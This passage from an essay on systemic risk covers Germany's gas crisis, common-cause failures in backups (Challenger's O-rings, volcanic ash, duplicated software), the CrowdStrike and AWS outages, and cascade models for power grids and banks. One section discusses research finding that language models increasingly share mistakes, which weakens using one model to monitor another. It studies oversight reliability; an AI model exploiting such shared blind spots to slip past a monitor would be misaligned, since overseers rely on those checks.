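The actual loss of output remains in dispute. Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, finds a short-run loss comparable to those from Covid-19 in 2020 and the financial crisis in 2008. German GDP fell by 4.2% in 2020, so a loss on that scale would probably lie above the range that Bachmann and colleagues gave. Krebs has his own forecast to defend, since he was among those who had predicted a loss of up to 12%. He also studies the whole 2022 energy crisis, including price rises that began before Russia closed the pipeline. Both sides have to estimate how Germany would have fared without the crisis, which nobody can observe.

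GDP also misses part of the harm. Spending on gas rose from about 1% of the national total to about 4%, and most of the extra money went abroad. A country can then produce as much as before and still be poorer, because its exports buy fewer imports. Krebs finds large falls in real wages.

The German case is also a milder test than it first appears, because total gas use fell by only 20%. The lost Russian deliveries had amounted to 41% of Germany's previous consumption, but extra imports from Norway and other countries replaced most of them. When σ is this low, the economic loss rises steeply with the size of the cut. With σ still at 0.05, the formula that gives a loss of 2.7% for a 20% cut gives 11% for a 30% cut and 36% for a 50% cut. Germany survived largely because it found other suppliers, so its experience is little evidence about what happens to an economy that loses an essential input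 altogether.

### Hours, months and years

The value of σ tends to be higher when people have longer to adapt. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle, after a rule in chemistry. A glassmaker probably cannot convert a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but may manage it in a few months. So a part that is essential at first can be dispensable a year later.

In the first hours after a supply is lost, almost nobody can change equipment or find a new supplier, so σ is close to zero. Whether the system stops then depends on its stocks and installed backups. German gas stores can hold about a quarter of a year's consumption, which gave firms time to adjust. Electricity grids store far less relative to what they deliver, and a hospital without a working generator loses power as soon as the grid fails.

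Stocks also explain why the date of the German cut-off mattered. Moll and colleagues calculate that if Germany had stopped buying Russian gas in April, its stores would still have been 25% full at the end of the winter, even if nobody had saved any more gas. The stores were actually 65% full, and the gas bought from April onwards amounted to 40% of storage capacity. Critics of an early embargo had argued that Germany got through the winter only because it kept filling its stores with Russian gas until August. An April cut-off would also have come just as the heating season ended, giving industry the whole summer to adapt. But prices would probably have risen sooner or further, so the economic cost might have been higher even without a physical shortage.

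After some months, other suppliers matter more than stockpiles, but they can help only if they have something to spare. The world's capacity to produce and ship liquefied gas was limited in 2022, so Europe obtained extra cargoes by outbidding buyers elsewhere. Part of Germany's adaptation therefore moved the shortage to other countries. If every country lost the same input at once, none could replace it with imports, and σ would be lower for the world than it was for Germany.

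Over several years, people can replace the equipment that made the input necessary. Households can insulate their homes and install heat pumps, and a government can build terminals for liquefied gas. Germany opened its first in December 2022, too late to contribute much that winter. Given enough time, people can do without most particular fuels or machines, although they may still need the heat or transport these provide.

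This difference in timing strengthens Jones's asymmetry for sudden losses. The values of σ that economists use to predict growth over decades describe an economy that has had time to adjust. An economy has not had that time when a loss is sudden, so a lower σ applies and the damage is greater than in the growth models. If the loss lasts, the damage should shrink as people find substitutes, provided that they and their institutions survive until then. A chemical company can close a plant for a winter and reopen it in spring, but a patient on a ventilator cannot wait an hour for the power to return.

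## Why backups fail together

A backup gives less protection than the reliability formulas imply if one event, like the flood in the hospital basement, can stop both copies. These common-cause failures can happen with or without a cascade.

In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet flew into volcanic ash south of Jakarta, and all four engines stopped within minutes. The pilots restarted the engines below the ash and landed. This was a common-cause failure, because the ash stopped all the engines and no engine damaged another. The Concorde crash of 2000 was instead a cascade, in which each failure led to the next. A metal strip on the runway cut one tyre, a piece of the tyre hit the wing, a fuel tank burst, the fuel caught fire, and the engines beside the fire lost power.

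In the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, a common-cause failure led to a cascade. A tsunami disabled all but one of the power station's thirteen emergency generators. Cooling then stopped, the fuel in three reactors melted, and the hydrogen this produced exploded.

A joint failure requires both a shared cause and a way for that cause to reach every copy. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) calls the second a coupling mechanism. Volcanic ash stopped all four engines because they drew in the same air. Nobody can prevent an eruption or a tsunami, but a power station can keep a tsunami from reaching all its generators by putting one on a hill.

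### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers needed to know how much such shared causes weaken a backup, and in the 1970s they began to use a simple model. It divides a part's failure probability, p, into two. A share β of the failures strikes all copies at once, and the rest strike each copy independently. A part and its backup then fail together with probability:

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose that p is 0.001 and β is 0.1. The probability that a shared cause disables both parts of a pair is then 0.0001, while separate failures add less than 0.000001, so nearly all the remaining danger comes from shared causes. The pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if failures were independent. A machine built from 1,000 such pairs has about a 90% chance of lasting the year, rather than the 99.9% it would have with independent failures. That is still far better than the 37% chance without backups.

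A third copy would hardly help, because the shared causes would disable it too. Halving β would nearly halve the pair's failure rate. So once a system has one backup, its owner usually gains more by making the copies less alike than by buying another.

Engineers estimate β from past failures. If a type of pump has failed 200 times and 20 of those failures belonged to joint events, β is 0.1. The estimate is difficult because joint events are rare, so analysts have to pool records from plants that differ in design and maintenance. Estimating β for software is even harder, because identical copies of a program contain the same bugs, and an input that crashes one will crash the others. Shorthill and colleagues adapt the model to the digital control systems of nuclear plants by looking at features of the software that could make its copies fail together.

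β is also partly an allowance for ignorance. If analysts know that two pumps share a cable, they can draw the cable in their diagram of the plant. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, reserves the common-cause term in such analyses for dependencies that may matter but whose mechanisms the diagram leaves out. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, an article on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, complain that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities together and then ignore the tiny result. A beta factor makes the result less tiny, but only by as much as the analysts thought to allow.

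### The second O-ring

The joint that leaked on the Challenger had two O-rings, and the second was a backup for the first. Jones, however, uses the O-ring as his example of one cheap part whose failure destroyed the whole shuttle.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, explained how both rubber O-rings in a booster joint could fail. Each booster was a stack of steel segments. At ignition, the pressure inside bent the joints between segments, and within about 0.6 seconds the gap the rings had to seal grew by 0.029 inches at the first ring and 0.017 inches at the second. The rings had to spring outward quickly enough to keep the gap closed. A squeezed ring recovered its shape five times as fast at 75°F as at 30°F. On the morning of the launch, the coldest part of the failed joint was at about 28°F, and the Commission judged it probable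 that "the O-rings", plural, did not follow the opening gap.

Cold was therefore one shared cause. Another was the bending of the joint, which affected both rings even in warm weather. Tests in 1977 had shown that the joint opened under pressure, although its designers had expected it to close. By 1982 managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the second ring stopped working as a backup once the pressure passed 40% of its maximum. Rainwater may also have frozen in the joint and pushed the second ring out of place. The Commission blamed a design that was too sensitive to six factors, including temperature and the size and reuse of the parts.

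Cold alone cannot explain why this joint failed, because the other five of its type did not visibly leak, though some were about as cold and as tightly fitted. The better evidence for the effect of cold comes from laboratory tests, in which tightly squeezed O-rings failed to seal at 25°F and sealed consistently only at 55°F. The flight record is less clear. Every launch below 61°F had damaged O-rings in joints of this type, compared with only four of the 21 warmer launches. But the three earlier cold flights had all followed a change in how technicians tested the seals, and that change also increased the damage.

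The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had first proposed two different kinds of seal, one pressed between flat faces and the other around the cylinder. Its engineers expected this to give a better backup because the two seals depended on different manufacturing tolerances and behaved differently during assembly. The Commission found that Thiokol then switched to two seals of the same kind, partly because this made the rocket easier to assemble. In the model, this change kept the number of copies the same and raised β. The original pair might still have failed in the cold, since both seals were rubber.

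The leak set off a cascade of failures. Smoke came from the joint less than a second after ignition, and a flame appeared at 58 seconds. The flame burned into the shuttle's external fuel tank, and at 72.6 seconds the fuel pressure in the main engines began to fall as the hydrogen tank gave way. The vehicle broke up almost at once. Challenger had a backup for the part that failed, but the backup shared that part's weaknesses.

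### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Software doesn't fail from physical causes such as cold, and engineers once hoped that programmers who worked separately would make different mistakes. A computer could then run several versions of a program and use the answer that most of them gave.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this hope in an experiment published in 1986. They gave 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each student worked alone and wrote a version that had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a separate reference program.

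Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together in two cases. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 130 joint failures. Some students had made the same error in logic, and others had made different errors that caused failures on the same awkward inputs, such as sets of points lying on one line.

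Using different versions still helped. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three of the programs would have failed in about 37 cases per million on average, compared with about 700 for a single program. That is a 19-fold improvement, but independent errors would have made it more than 600-fold. The exact figures apply only to one small program written by students, but the experiment refutes the assumption that separate authorship is enough to make errors independent.

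Companies now use one language model to check another, which raises the same question of whether the two will fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

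The 60% is the rate of agreement when both models are wrong, so it cannot serve as a beta factor. Part of the similarity may also be harmless. Accurate models miss mainly the hardest questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer. Some answer keys also contain errors, so two good models can agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues partly corrected for these effects by adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They still found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, so similarity could now be higher or lower. A company that buys a second model as a safeguard should measure how often the two fail together on its own work.

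### One supplier, many customers

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, warn that a compromised AI supply chain, which includes data, models and cloud services, can put otherwise independent organisations at risk together. For example, two electricity companies on different continents may buy software from the same supplier. A map of physical connections would not show this shared risk, because no power line links the two companies.

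On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike caused such a failure when it sent a faulty update to computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. According to the company's analysis, a new detection rule used 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing input from memory it was not allowed to access, which crashed Windows. Falcon runs in the most protected layer of Windows and loads early, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

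CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. A standby server was no help if it ran Falcon and had received the same file. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and CrowdStrike said that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

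Parametrix, a company that insures against computer outages, estimated that the outage directly cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of this. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million, but it was seeking compensation and so had reason to give a high figure. CrowdStrike replied that Delta's slow recovery was largely the airline's own fault. These dollar estimates exclude harm to patients. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego later found signs of disruption in the networks of 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could examine. CrowdStrike disputed their method, and a network disruption does not by itself show that a patient was harmed.

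The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing provider, began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, in its Virginia region. AWS traced it to the system that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many of its other services rely. For resilience, AWS ran three independent copies of the program that updates these addresses. The failure, as AWS described it, went as follows:

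1. One copy fell far behind the others while applying an old list of addresses.
2. A second copy applied a newer list and began to delete outdated ones.
3. The slow copy then overwrote the newer list with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted the old list, which was now in use, and left DynamoDB with no address at all.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the fault had spread to other services, and AWS needed about fifteen hours to return everything to normal. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep a copy of their work in another building. Those copies also lost access to DynamoDB, because all the zones in the region used the same address for it.

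Ookla, which owns the outage-tracking site Downdetector, counted more than 17 million reports from users in over 60 countries, though one person may have filed several. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, could estimate the insured loss only roughly, at between $38 million and $581 million. Parametrix estimated that American companies lost $500 million to $650 million, about a tenth of its figure for the CrowdStrike outage. The loss was probably smaller partly because AWS could repair its fault centrally, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to reach individual machines.

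AI developers share suppliers too, and several companies' incidents during tests of their models in 2026 involved the same outside contractor.

### When a backup adds danger

At AWS the backup copies contributed to the failure. If only one program had been updating the addresses, a slow copy could not have collided with a fast one. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued more generally that backups can add risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan objected that each new guard is one more person who might help a thief. Guards may pay less attention if they expect their colleagues to be watching, and managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

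The first of these objections has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that each of n copies of a part fails with probability p, and that each copy also has a small probability q of wrecking the whole system, as an aircraft engine might by bursting and tearing open the wing. The chance of losing the system is approximately:

P = pⁿ + nq

Adding copies reduces losses at first but eventually increases them. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.00001, a single copy leads to about 10,010 losses in a million trials. Two copies cut this to 120 and three to 31, but a fourth raises it to 40.

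Challenger's second O-ring created dangers of this kind. One part of the joint had to be longer to hold two rings, and the Commission found that the extra length made it bend more than the joint on the Titan rocket, which had one ring. The second ring also allowed technicians to test the seals by pumping air into the space between the two. To make sure the putty protecting the rings was not hiding a leak, they raised the test pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas could reach the first ring through them. The share of flights with damage to these joints rose from one in seven at the lowest test pressure to more than half at the highest.

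Complacency is harder to measure, but the Challenger record contains signs of it. In December 1982, NASA reclassified the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Several managers told the Commission that they had still believed the second O-ring would work in all but the worst cases. Their analysis at the time considered the shape of the joint but ignored the effect of cold on the rubber. In April 1985, the first O-ring in a different type of joint never sealed, and hot gas eroded the second. That July, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo, *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, that if the same thing happened in the type of joint that later failed, success would be "a jump ball". The Commission records that NASA responded with a formal constraint on launches, which the booster's project manager then regularly waived.

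The beta factor shows how much complacency would cancel a backup's benefit. With β at 0.1, two parts that each fail with probability 0.01 will both fail in slightly more than one in a thousand trials. A single part that fails with probability 0.001 is about as reliable, so if having a backup leads people to accept parts that fail ten times as often, the backup provides no benefit.

Sagan's examples come largely from accidents and near misses, which makes backups look worse than they are. When a backup works, as the second O-ring did on the April 1985 shuttle flight, the event usually gets only a repair note, while a failure may lead to a presidential commission. His argument is a good reason to check each additional backup for faults it could introduce, but it doesn't justify doing without backups.

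### One good system or many different ones

The dispute over shared suppliers predates cloud computing. In 2003, Daniel Geer and six other security experts argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was a danger because a single flaw could affect most of the world's computers. They compared this to a monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy the whole crop.

One argument for using a large supplier is its greater skill. AWS can employ engineers around the clock, replace faulty equipment quickly and learn from millions of customers, while a small hospital may have two technicians and an old server. AWS failures are noticeable because they stop so many customers at once, whereas nobody totals the downtime when thousands of small servers fail on different days.

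Using one supplier can make a system more reliable if the system needs all its parts. Suppose a hospital needs five computer services to operate, and each supplier fails on one day in a thousand. If five suppliers fail independently, the hospital stops on about five days in a thousand. If one supplier provides all five services and they fail together, the hospital stops on only one day in a thousand. Shared failures therefore reduce how often this kind of system stops, even though they make backups less effective.

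Society as a whole is less like a series system, because one hospital can take another's patients. If 100 hospitals each had their own computers, which failed independently on 1% of days, an average of one hospital would be down each day. If all 100 instead relied on a shared supplier that failed on 0.2% of days, each failure would take down every hospital, but the average would fall to 0.2 hospitals a day. If harm is proportional to the number of hospitals affected, the shared supplier would cause one-fifth as much harm.

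But harm usually rises faster than that, because each closed hospital sends its patients to the ones still open. If harm rises with the square of the number of hospitals affected, the shared supplier is ten times worse than separate systems. With separate systems, ten or more hospitals would be down on the same day about once in 36,000 years, whereas with the shared supplier all 100 would be down together about two days in every three years. The choice depends on whether users can stand in for one another and how long they can manage without the service. Sharing a payroll program is probably a sensible way to save money, but sharing the program that controls the ventilators needs a much stronger case.

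When many people rely on the same decision tool, it can also cause harm even if nothing breaks. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled employers who rank job applicants. An algorithm could be more accurate than each employer's own judgement and still lead to worse hiring overall if every employer used it, because they would all overlook the same good applicants. If employers judged separately, an applicant whom one overlooked would still have a chance with the next.

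The calculation for the 100 hospitals also depended on their separate systems being independent of one another. Customers often cannot tell whether systems are independent, because a supplier may not disclose which companies it relies on. A hospital group that leaves a large cloud provider for three small ones gains little protection if all three rent their servers from the company it left.

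## How one failure causes the next

The damage from a cascade depends on how many further failures each failure causes. The average of that number is the propagation rate, λ.

The simplest model of a cascade, called a branching process, works like a family tree. One initial failure has λ children on average, λ² grandchildren, λ³ great-grandchildren and so on. If λ is below 1, the generations shrink, and the expected total, including the initial failure, is:

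1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

The total is 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 barely changes the size of the average cascade, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the average cascade ten times as large. When λ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade may continue until everything that can fail has failed.

Chance also affects whether a failure spreads. Engineers usually assume that the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, which suits a failure that has a small chance of causing each of many others. With an average of λ = 0.9 children, about 41% of initial failures cause nothing further, and even at λ = 1.5 about 42% of cascades die out. A system can therefore survive several failures and still be close to collapse. Ruhl (2020), in *Governing Cascade Failures in Complex Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, notes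 that the same event in the same system sometimes triggers a cascade and sometimes does not, and that researchers have made little progress in predicting when it will.

### Measuring λ on power lines

Electricity companies record the minute at which each high-voltage line stops working. Ren and Dobson used such records to estimate λ (*Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, 2008). They assumed that outages more than an hour apart belonged to separate cascades and that, within a cascade, outages more than a minute apart belonged to successive stages. Their estimate of λ is the number of outages after the first stage of each cascade divided by the total number of outages. In nine years of records from a system of about 200 lines, 100 of the 396 outages came after the first stage, so λ was about 0.25.

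*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) applied the method to a larger set of records, covering 8,864 outages over ten years at a North American utility. The average λ was 0.29, so a cascade that began with one outage averaged only 1.4 outages in total. But λ rose as cascades went on. Each outage in the first stage led to an average of 0.18 outages in the next, and this rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 in later stages before levelling off at about 0.75. The table compares the outages counted with the number expected if λ had stayed at 0.29.

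| Stage | Outages recorded | Outages if λ were always 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 6,254 | 6,254 |
| 1 | 1,143 | 1,814 |
| 2 | 434 | 526 |
| 3 | 227 | 153 |
| 5 | 95 | 13 |
| 10 | 31 | 0.03 |

The constant rate predicts too many outages early on and far too few later. With λ at 0.75, each outage leads to four in total, so a cascade that has already lasted several stages is much more dangerous than a new one. The longest cascade in these records had 110 stages. Dobson, Carreras and Newman examined the sequence of line failures in real blackouts and found that large ones can even grow exponentially for a time (*Branching Process Models for the Exponentially Increasing Portions of Cascading Failure Blackouts*, 2005).

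Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, counted the generations in 6,687 cascades recorded over 14 years. In the curve he fitted to them, about one cascade in six goes beyond its first generation, and one in 200 reaches its tenth. If one in six continued at every generation, only one in ten million would reach the tenth. The fitted proportion is higher because the chance of a cascade lasting exactly k generations falls only about as fast as 1/k³. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) cites evidence from beyond one company, five years of data from across North America in which the number of lines lost in an event follows a similar curve.

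λ may rise because each lost line leaves the others carrying more, which makes the next failure more likely. Alternatively, the long cascades may be the ones that happened in bad weather. A gale can bring down ten lines in an hour without any of them affecting the others, and the method would still record some as parents and others as children. Ren and Dobson warn that a parent outage in their model need not have caused its children. Weather does matter. In Dobson's fitted curves, 3.7% of cascades during storms reach ten generations, against 0.4% at other times. But leaving out the storms lowers the overall share only from 0.5% to 0.4%, so storms cannot be the main explanation. Heatwaves or fires might account for some of the rest.

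Engineering also helps keep λ low. Automatic switches isolate a faulty line so that the fault doesn't damage its neighbours, and most of the recorded cascades caused no blackout. This protection can weaken over time. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007) describes how rising demand and pressure to make full use of the grid use up its spare capacity, while engineers upgrade it after blackouts. Some ways of preventing small blackouts could therefore make large ones more likely, perhaps because small blackouts prompt the upgrades. A λ measured over the past ten years may therefore be wrong for the coming decade.

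### Thresholds

The branching model counts failures but does not explain them. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) acknowledges that the model represents none of the physics. To explain why λ is high in one system and low in another, researchers have to model how the failure of one part causes the failure of the next.

Duncan Watts, then a sociologist at Columbia University, based his explanation on thresholds. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, had in mind fads and social norms as well as failing infrastructure. His model connects points, called nodes, at random and then proceeds as follows:

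1. Each node has a threshold, the share of its neighbours that must fail before it fails too.
2. One node fails.
3. Any node whose share of failed neighbours has reached its threshold also fails.
4. Step 3 repeats until no more nodes fail.

Suppose the nodes are companies, and each goes bankrupt when at least a fifth of its customers do. A company with ten customers can survive losing one, but a company with four cannot, because one is a quarter of its customers. Watts calls a node "vulnerable" if a single failed neighbour is enough to make it fail. A small failure can become a very large cascade only if the vulnerable nodes connect to one another across much of the network.

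Large cascades happen only at moderate levels of connection. If nodes have fewer than one connection on average, the network consists of small separate pieces, and a cascade soon reaches the edge of its own piece. Whitney's *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* explains that if nodes have many connections, few are vulnerable, because most have enough healthy neighbours to keep working. Just below the upper limit of the moderate range, cascades are very rare, but one that gets going takes down nearly the whole network. Watts found almost no medium-sized cascades there, so a long record of small failures would give no warning of a huge one.

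The model suits banks and companies better than physical infrastructure because it assumes that neighbours are interchangeable. A hospital that depends on ten outside services has to close if it loses its water, even though only a tenth of its neighbours have failed. Adding a connection makes a node safer only if the new neighbour can do the job of one that fails.

### Overloads

Power lines and roads can also fail because they take on the load of a part that has already failed. For example, three cables sharing a load of 90 units carry 30 each. If each can carry at most 40 and one fails, the other two must carry 45 each, and both burn out. If each could carry 50, the other two would keep working.

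Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, extended this idea to networks of thousands of nodes. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route between them. The load on a node is the number of these routes that pass through it, and its capacity is that load plus a safety margin:

Capacity = (1 + α) × initial load

When a node fails, its traffic switches to the next-shortest routes. Any node now above its capacity also fails, the traffic moves again, and this repeats until every remaining node can carry its load. The extra traffic can appear far from the original failure, because a route that avoids one city may pass through another on the far side of the country. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) gives an example in which the overloaded links are far from the broken one, so an engineer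 who checked only nearby links would miss them.

Motter and Lai found that how far a failure spreads depends mainly on which node fails first. They built networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more connections than the rest. Losing a random node usually did little harm because most nodes carried little traffic, but the loss of one of the busiest nodes disabled more than 3,000 others, even though every node had 20% spare capacity. In a network where each node had three connections, traffic was more evenly spread, and losing any single node caused no cascade even with only 5% spare capacity.

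When applied to a map of the western United States power grid, the model predicts that losing one heavily loaded station would leave fewer than half of the stations connected, even if every station could carry twice its normal load. This seems too pessimistic, because grid operators routinely plan for the sudden loss of any single large component, and large components do fail without blacking out half the West.

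### Networks that need each other

Failures can also spread from one network to another. Suppose that each failure in the power grid causes, on average, 0.5 more in the grid and 0.6 in the telephone network, and that each telephone failure causes 0.5 more in the telephone network and 0.6 in the grid. Either network alone would be safe, with a λ of 0.5, but together their λ is 1.1, so a cascade could grow without limit.

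Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, a preprint of a paper that appeared in *Nature* in 2010, worked out what happens when two networks depend on each other completely. Every node in network A needs one particular node in network B, which needs it in return. For example, a power station may need a computer to control it, while the computer needs electricity from the station. A node also has to belong to the main connected part of its own network, because a station cut off from the rest of the grid is assumed to be useless. The cascade then runs as follows:

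1. Some randomly chosen nodes in A fail, and so do their partners in B.
2. The loss cuts other nodes in A off from the main part of A. These nodes fail, and their partners in B fail with them.
3. B has different internal connections, so its losses isolate a different set of nodes. These fail and take their partners in A with them.
4. The damage passes back and forth until neither network loses any more nodes.

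Suppose nodes have k connections on average, placed at random. A single network keeps a large connected part if more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure, but two interdependent networks need more than 2.4554/k to survive. With an average of four connections, these thresholds are 25% and 61%, so the single network can lose almost 75% of its nodes and the pair only 39%.

The pair also collapses much more abruptly. The table shows how many nodes still work after the cascade, calculated from the model's equations with four connections per node.

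| Nodes left after the initial failure | Still working: one network | Still working: two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks steadily to nothing. The pair appears to keep working until the initial failure reaches about 39% of the nodes, and a slightly larger one destroys both networks. Just beyond this critical point, the cascade causes a long series of small losses, which an observer could easily mistake for a recovery, before the final collapse.

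A few very well-connected hubs help a single network resist random failures, because a random failure seldom hits a hub. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs can make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, which is easily cut off.

These results assume that every node has exactly one partner and fails as soon as that partner does. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in 2010 that if fewer nodes depend on the other network, the collapse becomes gradual again. Batteries and manual controls reduce this dependence. For example, a power station whose staff can run it by hand can keep working without the computer network.

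### Why connections help and then harm

Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) showed in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* that connections between banks can either absorb a loss or spread it, depending on its size. Having fewer connections is therefore not always the remedy.

As a simplified example, suppose ten banks can each lose £1 billion before failing. One collapses owing £7.5 billion, which it never repays. If every bank borrows from only one other bank, in a ring, the whole loss falls on a single creditor. That creditor absorbs £1 billion, fails, and leaves £6.5 billion unpaid to the next. Seven creditors fail in this way before the loss is small enough for the eighth to absorb. If the first bank had instead borrowed equally from all nine others, each would have lost £0.83 billion and none would have failed.

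| How the ten banks lend | Further failures: £7.5 billion unpaid | Further failures: £18 billion unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| In a ring | 7 | 9 |
| Everyone to everyone | 0 | 9 |
| Within two separate groups of five | 4 | 4 |

With £18 billion unpaid, the nine other banks have only £9 billion of reserves between them, and sharing the loss ruins them all. The separate groups do better because the loss cannot reach the other five banks. Instead, the failed group's depositors and other outside creditors bear more of it. The 2015 paper's general result is similar. When the loss is smaller than the spare funds in the whole system, the fully connected network is the safest and the ring the most fragile. Above that amount, the fully connected network becomes as fragile as the ring, and banks in weakly linked groups are safer.

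The dense network is therefore usually the better design, but it is worse in the rare cases that matter most for catastrophic risk. Years without a bank failure would not show that the design was safe, because the connections that prevented small failures could also spread a large one.

The model covers only unpaid debts between banks. In a real crisis, frightened customers also withdraw their money, and banks that sell assets in a hurry push down prices for everyone else. Ruhl cites the 2008 financial crisis as a cascade triggered by the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. But many banks had bought similar mortgage investments, so they would have lost money together even if they had not lent to each other. The crisis combined a common cause with a cascade, and the total losses are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

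### Testing the models on power grids

In *Do Topological Models Provide Good Information about Electricity Infrastructure Vulnerability?*, Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack (2010) tested how well simple network maps predict blackouts. They removed components from 40 areas of the eastern American grid, choosing some at random and others deliberately. For each case, they compared two measures based only on the map, including the average distance between nodes, with the size of the blackout in a simulation that modeled the flow of electricity.

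By every measure, targeted removals did more harm than random ones, but the worst targets differed from measure to measure. Across individual cases, the map-based measures correlated only mildly with blackout size. One reason is that electricity divides among all available paths according to their resistance rather than following the shortest route, so a line that looks unimportant on a map may carry a heavy load. The researchers concluded that such maps can be misleading when used alone. Their benchmark was itself a simulation, however, so the test shows that the maps leave out important physics, but it doesn't show that the more detailed model predicts real blackouts accurately.

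Mert Korkali and colleagues (2017) applied a similar test to Buldyrev and colleagues' model of interdependent networks. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, they compared it with three more realistic models of a power grid and its communications. In the simple model, links between the networks can only transmit failure. In the realistic models, they also let operators see problems and control distant equipment, so operators can reduce the load before more lines fail. Adding links made the system safer in two of the three realistic models. The exception was the most extreme one, where failures passed between the networks most easily.

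Whether a link is dangerous depends on what it does for the system and how easily a failure can cross it. A control cable can help to stop a blackout if its equipment has its own battery, but without one it stops working just when the operators need it. Counting the connections between two infrastructures cannot distinguish these cases.

### Italy in 2003

The best-known real example of interdependent networks collapsing is the blackout that struck almost all of Italy on 28 September 2003 and affected more than 50 million people. In the published version of their paper, Buldyrev and colleagues say that power stations shut down and disabled parts of the internet, and that the loss of communications then caused more power stations to fail. If this is correct, failures passed back and forth between the two networks, as they do in the paper's model.

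The official investigation by UCTE, then the association of European grid operators, describes a different sequence. A power line in Switzerland failed after electricity arced to a tree. Its load moved to other lines, and about 24 minutes later a second Swiss line also failed after contact with a tree. The remaining lines into Italy then overloaded and disconnected. Italy had been importing about a quarter of its electricity, and its own power stations could not make up the difference. As the supply frequency fell, many of the stations switched off automatically, and the country lost power.

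Overloads and a shortage of generation are enough to explain this collapse without any internet failure. The blackout damaged communications, railways and health care, and communication problems can slow efforts to restore power. But the damage mostly spread outward from the grid, and there is much weaker evidence that it then made the blackout grow.

The 2010 map that illustrated the model used the real locations of Italian power stations and internet servers, but it linked each server to the nearest station. Distance is a reasonable guess at which station a server depends on, but the map doesn't show which computers controlled which stations on the night of the blackout. The blackout is therefore good evidence that overloads can cascade, but it gives the model little support.

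### How far cascades travel between sectors

For *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (2009), Eric Luiijf and colleagues analysed the European events in a database of more than 2,375 serious infrastructure failures worldwide, collected from news reports. Failures spread from one sector to another often enough to matter, but most cascades began in energy or telecommunications, and most ended after a single step. The researchers found hardly any reports of a failure returning to the sector where it started, although such loops are normal in many models of infrastructure.

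Because the database relies on news reports, it can miss long cascades and loops. Journalists may report that a power cut stopped the trains without mentioning that the stopped trains kept repair crews from reaching the substation. They are also unlikely to hear about a cascade that a backup stopped, so failures look more likely to spread than they are. The database covers only a few years, which is too short to learn much about the rarest events.

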